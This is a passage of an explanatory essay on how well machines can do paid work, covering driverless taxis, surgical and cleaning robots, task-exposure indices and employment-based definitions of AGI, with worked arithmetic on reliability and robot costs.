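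Waymo has several rivals. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat.

Waymo publishes its crash record in unusual detail. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates how many crashes, regardless of fault, average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

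| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, so other researchers can check it. The most debatable step is an adjustment for the 32 percent of injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall to about 700, which is still nearly four times Waymo's total. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes, perhaps because a car can do little about a careless driver behind it.

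The record covers only some kinds of driving. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance.

It is less clear whether the cars are cost-competitive. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. These figures don't measure the cost of a ride, because the division includes other businesses and Waymo is spending heavily on expansion. But they show that a machine can be reliable at a low-paid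 job well before it is profitable.

### From a good demonstration to a taxi service

A truck at Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that an early Waymo car had taken him on a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. Karpathy thought at the time that the technology was very close.

He now explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. Each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

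Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. To match that, a car would have to get through each mile safely with a probability of

1 − 1/400,000 = 99.99975%,

which is between five and six nines. A car with only the first nine would still complete a ten-mile demonstration about one time in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%). If Karpathy's rule is right, its engineers would have done less than a fifth of the work. The rule comes from experience rather than measurement, but it fits the decades between the first demonstrations and the first taxis.

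Patel suggested that AI might spread to other kinds of work faster than it has to driving. Much of the effort in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which engineers can now get from general AI models. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that effort the models really save, because they still make many mistakes.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers a rough measure of how fast driving has improved. METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For driving, it used reports from Tesla owners of how far their cars went before a person took over. If a person takes over once every 100 minutes on average, and is equally likely to do so at any moment, the horizon is

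100 × ln 2 ≈ 69 minutes.

Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software and reasoning tasks doubled every two to six months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in 20 months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter than those for software but grew at a similar rate, so the need for vision doesn't by itself explain driving's slow progress.

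The driving figures are weak evidence. Owners may turn the system on only where they expect it to work, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo had not published the data needed to compare them. A 50 percent success rate is also a very low standard for a taxi.

### Why driving was easier than cleaning

A self-driving car's software mostly has to choose how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake, whereas a robot making a bed has to coordinate its arms, fingers and legs. The car also has to avoid touching things, so its software never has to work out how a duvet will fold or how hard to grip a client's arm.

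Cars were already reliable machines with precise controls, so engineers didn't have to invent a body for the software. Waymo added sensors and computers to existing cars. Roads have lanes, signs and traffic laws, and a company can map them in advance and avoid the difficult ones. When the software's confidence is low on a city street, the car can usually slow down or stop.

Driving also produces a great deal of data. Waymo's 271 million miles are about what a typical American would drive in 20,000 years. Many states require teenagers to do about 50 hours of supervised practice before they get a licence. Teenagers have already spent years learning to see and move, but the contrast still fits Erdil's claim that the brain has better algorithms for such skills.

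Remote staff still help Waymo's cars. Hubbard reports that they assisted the company's California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. Karpathy had warned that companies had partly just moved the person out of sight. But the cars stop for help only about once every 200 miles, whereas Tau's cleaning robots need an operator for most of their work.

Faster roads are still harder for driverless cars, and stopping on a freeway is much more dangerous than stopping on a city street. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and returned to them gradually from the end of July. Miles driven without a passenger also add to the cost of each ride, and they made up 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the second.

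Some driving jobs also include work that a self-driving car can't do. A taxi driver may load a suitcase or help a frail passenger to the door, though many rides require neither. A delivery driver has to carry nearly every parcel through gates and up stairs. American employers pay light truck drivers $48 billion a year and taxi drivers $2 billion, so taxi driving, the kind of driving that machines do best, accounts for little of the pay.

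Driving is therefore only a partial counterexample to the paradox. For most of the time since 1986, it was a low-paid job that relied on perception and movement, and machines did it badly, so until very recently it would have belonged beside cleaning in the table.

### What surgical robots do today

Almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, and a surgeon controls every movement those robots make, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). In the best-known system, da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls while watching a magnified image. Instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale. Surgeons still controlled the robots used in hospitals in September 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026).

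Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, works far better in surgery than in house cleaning. As with Tau's cleaners, control is a bigger limit than the robot's body for much of the work. Even a general-purpose body may be enough for some operations. In July 2026, surgeons used remotely controlled humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs (Cockerill, *World First*, 2026).

For about two decades, surgeons using the da Vinci robot could feel almost none of the force they applied, so they judged how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. Skilled surgeons can evidently operate without feeling that force, although they had handled living tissue during their training. The latest version, da Vinci 5, adds force feedback.

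### Operating without a surgeon

The best-known experiment in autonomous surgery is *SRT-H* (2025), by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues. Their robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. It used two AI models. One generated the next instruction in words from the camera images, either a new step or a correction to the last one. The other turned that instruction into movements of the robot's arms.

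The robot learned from captioned videos of surgeons operating on dead pigs. The researchers then tested it on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, removed from pigs along with the livers. The procedure had 17 steps. According to TechRound, the team varied the starting positions and added a dye that looked like blood. The robot succeeded on all eight without a person stepping in, though it was slower than a human surgeon, as Donlon notes.

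The robot's ability to correct itself was important because, as with Figure's bed-making robots, a small slip did not have to ruin the whole procedure. But eight successes are too few to establish a high success rate. A robot that succeeded only 69 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot does no worse, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without a single such injury, because

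0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

They would also need living patients, who breathe and bleed. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, performed autonomous keyhole surgery on a live pig in 2022, according to New Atlas, but robots of that generation depended much more on careful planning beforehand. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots in a smaller role, managing the thread while a surgeon stitches, and concluded that this is feasible.

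GDN Online reported that Axel Krieger, who led the SRT-H research, compared the robot to a self-driving car that can "navigate any road, in any condition". No such car exists, and Waymo's cars drive on roads the company has mapped. They can also usually stop if something goes wrong, whereas a surgical robot cannot simply stop after cutting an artery. Self-driving companies began with a person ready to take the wheel, and developers of surgical robots could gather evidence in the same way, with a surgeon ready at the console.

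### Why radiologists still have jobs

Radiologists are also highly paid doctors, but reading a scan requires no dexterity. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, because AI would read images better within five years. In tests, programs soon matched radiologists at finding particular diseases. Yet in 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology.

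One reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. In 2013, Dhanoa and colleagues reported that radiologists at three Canadian hospitals spent about 36 percent of their time on it. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. If a machine took over all the reading and nothing else, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many scans (1/0.64), but hospitals would still need radiologists.

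That doesn't explain why demand grew. If the number of scans were fixed, the same change would let a hospital employ 36 percent fewer radiologists. Doctors have been ordering more scans, and many AI programs look for only a few conditions or do worse on images from an unfamiliar hospital. Somebody also has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that an AI system with an eight-hour time horizon can do roughly what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours. A professional who knows the patients, colleagues and history of a case can do more in that time.

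A taxi driver's job is mostly one task, so a car that drives itself well can do most of it. A surgeon's job, like a radiologist's, combines several tasks. Besides operating, surgeons decide whether to operate, explain the risks and look after patients afterwards. AI may take over some of the talking and paperwork before it can operate, even though the same salary covers all of this work.

### Dexterity and openness

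A job's difficulty for machines seems to depend less on its pay than on two features of the work. One is sensorimotor demand, especially dexterity. The other is openness, meaning how much the setting can vary in ways that engineers can't prepare for. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* treats the difference between closed and open domains as the main lesson of five or six decades of research on machine reasoning. The rough judgements below suggest that the distinction is also useful for physical work.

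| Work | Pay | Dexterity | Openness | Machines' record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi in a mapped city | Low | Low | Fairly high | Reliable, with occasional remote help |
| Folding identical napkins | Low | Moderate | Low | 99.4% success in one long run |
| Tidying an unfamiliar home | Low | High | High | 56% of trials completed |
| Reshaping the cornea with a laser | High | Low | Low | Routine, with a surgeon supervising |
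| Removing a gallbladder | High | High | Fairly high | Part of the operation, on eight dead organs |

Laser eye surgery is a useful test because surgeons are well paid whichever operation they perform. The laser follows a computer-calculated pattern and adjusts for small movements of the eye. Machines have done this since the 1990s, although the surgeon prepares the eye and remains responsible. Within this one profession, machines took over a precise task in a closed setting long before they could handle soft organs.

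Neither dexterity nor openness is enough on its own to predict how hard a job is for machines. Openness alone would make driving look harder than surgery, because a city street is in some ways more open than an operating theatre, where the staff control the lighting and the patient lies still. Driving became manageable for machines because it needs little dexterity and because mapping made the streets less open than they are for a human driver. In the table, machines do badly only where the work is both dexterous and fairly open.

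The consequences of failure also make these jobs harder to automate, as they do in care work, because machines need several more nines of reliability. This helps explain why driving took so long to automate despite its simple controls, and it will slow the automation of surgery too.

Some evidence from outside physical work suggests that price is a poor guide to difficulty. METR found no significant correlation between the price range of freelance programming tasks and OpenAI's o1 model's success on them, though this result covers only one model and one kind of work.

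The five rows can't show that pay is useless as a predictor, because they were chosen to include both high-paid and low-paid examples of success and failure. People may also call a setting "open" because they have seen a robot fail in it. A fairer test would have people grade settings for openness before seeing how machines performed, and could then compare tasks within one occupation. If openness matters as much as these cases suggest, surgical robots should take over planned, standardised steps such as stitching well before emergency operations on badly injured patients, even if surgeons earn the same for both.

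## Does pay predict what machines can do? Studies of all US job tasks

A few selected jobs can show that pay sometimes doesn't match how hard the work is for machines, but not how often this happens. To find the overall pattern, economists have given every US occupation a score for its exposure to a given technology. Most of the recent scores start from O*NET, which divides about 900 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. The studies disagree about whether low-paid or high-paid work is more exposed, largely because they cover different technologies.

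### From rule-following computers to patents

For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to specify every step of a task before a machine could do it. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), David Autor argued that this requirement determined which jobs computers replaced. The title refers to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A payroll clerk follows rules that a programmer can copy, but a manager winning over a client and a cleaner working around a guest's belongings both rely on tacit knowledge, which they can't fully explain.

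Clerical, sales and repetitive factory jobs mostly paid middling wages, and their share of employment shrank as computing became cheap. Professional and managerial jobs and low-paid service jobs both grew as a share of employment. Pay was therefore related to machine difficulty in those decades, but not linearly, because middle-wage work was the easiest to automate. Employment is only an indirect measure of difficulty, though, because foreign competition also removed factory jobs, and an employer saves more by replacing a clerk than a cleaner.

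Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected this pattern to change. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), they and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce these judgements from nine O*NET ratings and applied it to 702 occupations. The model classified 47 percent of American jobs as at high risk of automation, and higher-paid occupations tended to be at lower risk.

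Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89 percent chance of automation, which looks sound now that driverless taxis are in service. But they gave housekeeping cleaners a 69 percent chance, mathematicians 5 percent and developers of application software 4 percent, and machines have since made far more progress in mathematics and programming than in cleaning. Robots may still take over cleaning, since the forecast had no firm date, but it predicted the order of progress poorly. Six of the nine job ratings they used concerned creativity or social skill, which made well-paid jobs look safe.

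Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford, measured exposure to robots, software and AI separately in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019) by comparing the wording of patents with the wording of job tasks. If many AI patents mention diagnosing disease, for example, a job that involves diagnosing disease counts as exposed to AI. He found that exposure to robots was highest in low-paid jobs, to software in middle-paid jobs and to AI in well-paid jobs. Because he used the same method for all three, the differences must come from the patents.

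Patents record what inventors hope to sell rather than what machines can reliably do. Inventors also have more reason to patent machines that replace expensive workers, which could make well-paid jobs look more exposed than they are. But the same bias would apply to robot patents, which still showed low-paid jobs as more exposed.

### What language models could do and what people use them for

Webb's AI patents came before ChatGPT. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues rated O*NET tasks by whether language models could speed them up. According to Anthropic, which used the ratings in a March 2026 study of its own, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if this would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

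People and GPT-4 gave the tasks similar ratings. Schaal (2025) summarises the result in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reporting that 80 percent of American workers are affected to some extent and 19 percent are affected in at least half of their tasks. Exposure generally rose with pay. But the scores measure how useful language models could be rather than how many workers they could replace, because making a task twice as fast is different from doing it alone. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time still has to spend the other half working on it.

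Anthropic's March study measured which of these tasks people were using its model, Claude, to do. It counted a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's records showed enough use of it at work. It gave full weight to fully automated use and half weight to use in which Claude assisted a person. Anthropic then averaged the results across each occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

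Actual use was far behind the theoretical scores. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Some of the gap comes from law and habit. For example, Eloundou and her colleagues gave the highest score to authorising prescription refills, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

The quarter of workers with the highest coverage earned 47 percent more on average than the 30 percent with none. Workers with no coverage included cooks, dishwashers, bartenders and lifeguards. This comparison leaves out the 45 percent of workers in between, so it doesn't show whether coverage rises steadily with pay.

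Usage is also a biased measure of ability. Employers have more reason to buy AI for highly paid workers, even if it could help lower-paid ones equally. The data also cover only Claude, which is especially popular for programming. Still, the results broadly agree with other evidence. Schaal cites research on Microsoft's Copilot in which usage correlated with Eloundou's scores at more than 0.7. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence*, also finds higher exposure among better-paid workers, but adds that this depends on how they use AI.

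Two of the most exposed jobs in Anthropic's ranking pay less than the US median. Computer programmers came first, with 75 percent coverage, but customer service representatives came second, and data entry keyers, who copy information into computers, were also near the top with 67 percent. Andrej Karpathy had suggested looking for early automation in call centres, and the high coverage of customer service work suggests that a job doesn't have to pay well for language models to become useful in it.

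Anthropic had also tried to account for failures in a January 2026 report. Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks, so counting every task it attempted would overstate what it could do. After this adjustment, Claude was still proficient in large parts of the work of both data entry keyers and database architects. Both jobs are done entirely on a computer, but database architects earn roughly three times as much.

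### Schaal's index

Scores based on current technology go out of date quickly. Jacob Schaal, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tried to avoid this by scoring tasks on features that should make them easy or hard for any AI system. He took the features largely from Erdil's evolutionary argument. He scored each task 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 always meaning easiest to automate.

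| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 2 if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance (PV) | Trained workers perform about equally well | Some trained workers do far better than others |
| Data abundance (DA) | Hardly any digital examples exist | Many examples exist online |
| Tacit knowledge (TK) | The task takes long training and experience | A beginner can do it by following clear procedures |
| Algorithmic efficiency gap (AG) | The human brain has a large advantage, as in handling objects | The task is mostly digital and needs little social or contextual understanding |

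Performance variance reflects Erdil's rule of thumb that machines should master a task sooner if people differ widely at it.

Schaal gave the scoring instructions to three AI models, OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and averaged their answers. The exposure of occupation *j* is

Eⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ × ¼ (PVᵢ + TKᵢ + DAᵢ + AGᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ,

where *i* stands for each task in the occupation. The weight *w* is 2 for a task that O*NET lists as core to the job and 1 for any other task. Exposure can therefore range from 0 to 2.

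Take an imaginary programming job with two tasks. The core task is fixing faulty code, which might score 2 for variance, 1 for tacit knowledge, 2 for data and 2 for the efficiency gap, an average of 1.75. The other is agreeing with clients what the software should do, which might score 1, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. The job's exposure is

(2 × 1.75 + 1 × 0.75) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.42.

Making a bed would probably score 0 on every factor except tacit knowledge, where it would score 2 because a beginner can learn it quickly. Its average would be 0.5.

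Management, science and technical occupations were the most exposed groups, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top. Riggers, oil and gas labourers and power-line installers and repairers ranked near the bottom. Exposure generally rose with pay, but there were clear exceptions, such as power-line workers, who earn well above the US median. Schaal's pay charts average jobs at each wage level, which hides how much individual jobs differ. He found no clear link between exposure and the number of people in an occupation.

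### How tacit knowledge affects the result

Schaal finds that better-paid work requires more tacit knowledge. He also writes that tacit knowledge is the only factor with a negative relationship to wages, which seems to contradict this finding. The two statements are consistent because his scoring instructions give a 0 to tasks that need a great deal of tacit knowledge. TK in the formula therefore measures how little tacit knowledge a task needs, and it falls as pay rises.

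On this factor, better-paid work is harder to automate. Overall exposure still rises with pay because all four factors count equally and the other three outweigh this one. Schaal acknowledges that he could have weighted them differently. Autor considered tacit knowledge the main obstacle to automation, and someone who agreed with him might give it enough weight to remove the link between exposure and pay, or even reverse it.

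The instructions also use an unusual definition of tacit knowledge, based mainly on training and seniority, whereas Polanyi was concerned with whether people can put what they know into words. Bed-making involves a good deal of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because a cleaner can't explain how hard to grip a duvet, but very little on Schaal's scale, because nobody needs years of experience to do it. A definition closer to Polanyi's would lower the exposure scores of cleaning and similar work, making exposure rise more steeply with pay.

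### How far the index tests the theory

Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and her colleagues, although the two sets of instructions were very different. He takes this as evidence that rating tasks with AI models is a sound method. At that correlation, one set of scores accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the two sets of scores aren't independent. In both studies, AI models read the same short task descriptions. Schaal's efficiency factor also depends on whether a person could do the task mostly through a digital interface, which is similar to whether a language model could help with it. Of his four factors, this one has the strongest link to Eloundou's scores in his own statistical comparison.

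A more serious problem is that the instructions contain the theory. They state that high variance suggests a task that evolution has not optimised and that "may be easier to systematize". They also give repairing household plumbing as an example of work where the brain has a large advantage, and writing software documentation as one where it has almost none. Given these instructions, it is not surprising that the models rated manual work as hard to automate and office work as easy. Schaal concedes that the examples may have influenced the scores for software engineering, but thinks they explain little of the overall match with Erdil's forecasts.

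The index therefore shows what Erdil's theory implies for the whole labour market, but it doesn't test whether the theory is true. One of Schaal's examples suggests a weakness in the theory. He gives designing automated trading strategies the top score for variance because some traders earn far more than others. But some of that variation is luck, and Arvind Narayanan listed predicting stock prices among the tasks that are hard for both people and machines.

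The models' ratings also had flaws. Scores from o4-mini had a correlation of 0.81 with Claude's but only 0.60 with Gemini's. Gemini successfully rated only about 60 percent of the tasks, and it gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its title. This probably explains why pharmacy technicians were among the five most exposed occupations. Schaal suggests having people check the ratings directly.

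After controlling for other measures, jobs that Frey and Osborne had earlier considered likely to be automated tended to score lower on Schaal's index. Jobs with more routine manual work also scored lower, while those with more routine mental work scored higher. Researchers' expectations about which jobs were most exposed changed as AI moved from programs that followed rules to models that learn from text.

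### What robots can do, and where

Language models can't drive or pack boxes, so their scores leave out nearly half of American working time. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), published on September 30, provides a similar index for robots, which it defines as machines that sense and act on the physical world autonomously. A Korean summary, 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports that physical tasks take up 46 percent of working hours and that robots can do 74 percent of this work under some conditions. That comes to

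0.46 × 0.74 ≈ 34% of all working hours.

Anthropic graded each task by the kind of environment in which a robot could do it. The easiest is a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line. Next is a fairly orderly place that people also use, such as a warehouse, and the hardest is an unpredictable place, such as a city street. A task counts towards the 34 percent that robots can do "under some conditions" even if they can do it only in the easiest environment.

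The grades help explain how Anthropic's total can be high when robots perform poorly in homes, since a job description may not distinguish folding identical napkins at a fixed table from folding a stranger's towels. Rivière and Denain applied a stricter standard and found that robots do not yet do most industrial tasks commercially either. Anthropic's total reflects whether any machine can do a task, which is weak evidence of how reliably robots do it in ordinary workplaces.

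As with Schaal's index, AI did much of the rating. According to a Japanese article on the study, *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (中村, 2026), Anthropic used Claude to analyse the jobs and estimate working time, robot ability and cost. Where there was no direct evidence about a task, it sometimes judged robots by their performance on a similar one. This is risky because small changes can make a robot fail. Anthropic could check the ratings against trials in real workplaces, or against the judgements of roboticists who had not seen the ratings.

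Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously could not do. If that rate continues, it will take about 34 years for them to become able to do half of what remains (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5).

### Why the link with pay changes direction

Workers with high exposure to robots tend to be lower paid, less educated and male. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but robots can do little of the work in nursing and general repair, even in carefully controlled places. The relationship between pay and exposure is therefore the opposite of the one for language models, as Webb's study of patents had suggested.

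At first this looks like evidence against Moravec's paradox, since robots seem to find low-paid work easier. But an exposure score depends on how much of a job is physical as well as on how hard the physical parts are. Suppose that physical tasks make up 80 percent of a kitchen worker's job and robots can do 70 percent of them, while physical tasks make up only 10 percent of an architect's job and robots can do 90 percent of them. The scores are

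kitchen worker: 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%

architect: 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%.

The kitchen worker's job is far more exposed to robots, although robots are better at the architect's physical tasks. Low-paid jobs tend to involve more physical work, so they would be more exposed to robots even if pay were unrelated to how hard each physical task was. Similarly, better-paid jobs are more exposed to language models partly because more of the work is done at a desk.

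A fairer test would compare physical tasks only with each other, and desk tasks only with each other. The evidence so far is limited to examples. Among physical jobs, nursing pays well and is hard for robots, but general repair is also hard and pays close to the median. Among desk jobs, programmers and data entry keyers are both highly exposed, though their pay differs greatly. Whether a job is done at a desk is probably a better guide to which machines can do it than its pay is.

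Some jobs may be low-paid partly because robots can do them, which would help explain the link between pay and what machines can do. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs with high robot exposure than in others. This is a correlation, and other changes, such as foreign competition, could have affected the same jobs.

Anthropic estimates that robots or language models can do, or help with, about 80 percent of all job tasks by working time. The rest is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Physical work that robots can't do takes up about 12 percent of working hours (46 − 34), so at least 8 of the remaining 20 percentage points must be work that isn't physical.

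### When people are cheaper than robots

Even when robots can do a job, employers often have no reason to use them. Anthropic found that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. These tasks account for less than a hundredth of the working time spent on all the tasks robots can do. 中村 reports that the estimate compares the annual cost of a robot, including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, with the annual cost of people doing the same amount of work.

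An imaginary hotel robot shows how these costs add up. Suppose that it cleans as well and as fast as a person and works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year. It costs $100,000 to buy and install, and lasts five years. Maintenance and electricity cost $15,000 a year, and supervision costs $6,000. Its cost per hour is

($20,000 + $15,000 + $6,000) ÷ 2,000 = $20.50.

Using a robot to replace a cleaner on the median wage of $17.07 an hour would cost the hotel an extra $6,860 a year. The same robot would save an employer $8,020 a year if it replaced someone on the US median wage of $24.51 an hour.

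Payroll taxes narrow the gap for the cleaner, but only to about $2 an hour. The robot's speed and hours of use matter much more. The table assumes that the robot lasts five years however much it works, and that maintenance, electricity and supervision costs double if it works twice as long.

| How the hotel uses the robot | Cost of doing one hour of a person's work |
|---|---:|
| One shift a day, at human speed | $20.50 |
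| Two shifts a day, at human speed | $15.50 |
| One shift a day, at half human speed | $41.00 |
| Two shifts a day, at half human speed | $31.00 |

If the robot worked at human speed, running it for a second shift would make it cheaper than a cleaner. But hotels need most of their rooms cleaned in the few hours between one guest leaving and the next arriving, so the robot may have little to do on a second shift. Warehouses can run day and night, which may be one reason packing is among the few kinds of work in which robots are cost-competitive, even though it is low-paid. 최 reports that robots can do 97 percent of the tasks in such jobs, so an employer doesn't need to keep a person on to do the rest.

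Robots with cameras can weld, but welders also do tasks that are harder to automate, such as moving large parts into position, climbing ladders and inspecting the finished work. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing people, according to 최. A robot can therefore be cheaper than people at a job's central task but much more expensive at the whole job.

Estimates of robot costs vary enormously, from $2 to $35 an hour in the title of Minevich (2026), *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*. Counting only the purchase price can produce the $2 figure. A $20,000 home robot that worked full-time for five years would cost $2 an hour before repairs and supervision. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that a public filing implies a cost of about $51 an hour for one warehouse robot on a single shift. If all of that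 cost were fixed, running the robot for three shifts would reduce it to $17 an hour, almost exactly a cleaner's wage, but in practice repairs and electricity would keep it higher.

A change in wages can alter the result of this comparison even if robots stay the same. A care robot that was as capable as an aide and cost $20.50 an hour would be too expensive at aides' median wage of $17.21, but worth buying if aides earned about $21.50, as they might without a care penalty. Low pay is therefore a barrier to automating care work, separate from the difficulty of lifting or washing someone.

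Cheaper robots will weaken this barrier, but past trends suggest this will take a long time. Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year, according to 최. At that rate, a further 20 percent fall would take just over seven years and make robots cost-competitive for only 0.8 percent of working hours. Anthropic estimates that reaching 10 percent of job tasks would take 40 years, by which time prices would have fallen by about 70 percent (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30).

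In the hotel example, even the gap of $3.43 an hour would take about 14 years to close if the purchase and installation cost fell by 3 percent a year and other costs stayed the same. Maintenance and supervision account for half of the robot's annual cost, and cheaper hardware doesn't necessarily reduce them. More reliable robots would reduce them, because they would need less help from people.

The 40-year estimate projects past trends forward and could easily be too pessimistic. Mass production could bring prices down faster, and better software could make robots quicker and more reliable. 中村 notes that Anthropic also modelled faster progress, and that the calculations hold wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages instead rose by 1 percent a year while robot prices fell by 3 percent, the price of robots relative to wages would fall as far in about 30 years as Anthropic projects it to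 fall in 40.

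## Defining AGI by paid work: Nilsson, OpenAI and GDPval

Language models do best at desk work and robots at driving and other narrow physical tasks, so anyone who defines AGI by paid work has to decide how much physical jobs should count. In a 2005 paper, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson gave them full weight. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a program has to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". It would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines could perform acceptably.

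### The employment test

Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a government website that listed vacancies. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit group that promotes new technologies, reproduces his sample of 22 jobs. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also housekeeping cleaner, dishwasher, home health aide and roofer's helper. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of these, and he replied, "After all, humans do all of those things."

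Each job counts once, regardless of how many people do it or what they earn. A machine that could do a geographer's job would score 1 out of 22, or about 4.5 percent. A machine that could do a home health aide's job would get the same score, although the United States has fewer than 2,000 geographers and more than four million aides.

About ten of the 22 jobs consist mainly of desk work or conversation, so a machine with no physical skill could score at most about 45 percent on this sample. The count is rough because some of these jobs include physical tasks. A receptionist also takes in parcels, for example, and a hotel manager inspects rooms.

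According to MIRI's *What is AGI?*, Nilsson decided later in the paper that machines need only be able to automate the jobs, whether or not employers use them. He noted that many jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy whip manufacturing did. His test therefore depends on what machines can do and how reliably, but not on what they cost. A robot that cleaned hotel rooms well would pass even if it cost $100 an hour and no hotel would use it.

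It is less clear whether the test requires one machine to do every job. Figure trained a separate version of its model for each of three household chores, and a large enough collection of such specialists could get full marks even if none of them could learn a new job. That collection would be a poor example of general intelligence. But no person could do all 22 jobs without years of training, so it seems unfair to demand that a machine do them all at once. A better requirement might be that one system can learn any job on the list in a reasonable time.

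Scoring today's machines takes a lot of judgement. Proofreading and hand packing are the strongest candidates for jobs that count as automated, since language models correct text well and Anthropic estimates that robots can do 97 percent of the tasks in packing jobs. Programming is harder to score. AI writes most of the new code at some companies, but Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its tasks. Robots do only parts of a cleaner's or an aide's job. A strict examiner would probably pass machines on two or three of the 22 jobs, a score of 9 to 14 percent.

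### Making coffee in a strange house

In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and his colleagues turned the remark into a test in 2012. The robot has to find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in a cupboard. As the Foresight Institute points out, a housekeeping cleaner's job includes this kind of skill, so a machine that passed the whole employment test should pass the coffee test too.

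In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed four possible tests of AGI in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty.

| Test, easiest first in Muehlhauser's ranking | What the machine has to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, under the rules for the $100,000 Loebner Prize | Convince half the judges that it is human in a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures | Models have passed shorter tests in text |
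| Coffee test | Make coffee in an ordinary American home it has never seen | Robots can do similar chores in strange homes, unreliably |
| Robot college student test | Take university classes as people do and earn a degree | Models can do much of the written work, but robots can't do everything a student does |
| Employment test | Be able to automate economically important jobs | Machines can do a few whole jobs and parts of many others |

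Conversation did turn out to be the easiest. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. The Loebner rules were stricter, and nobody won the $100,000 prize before the competition stopped.

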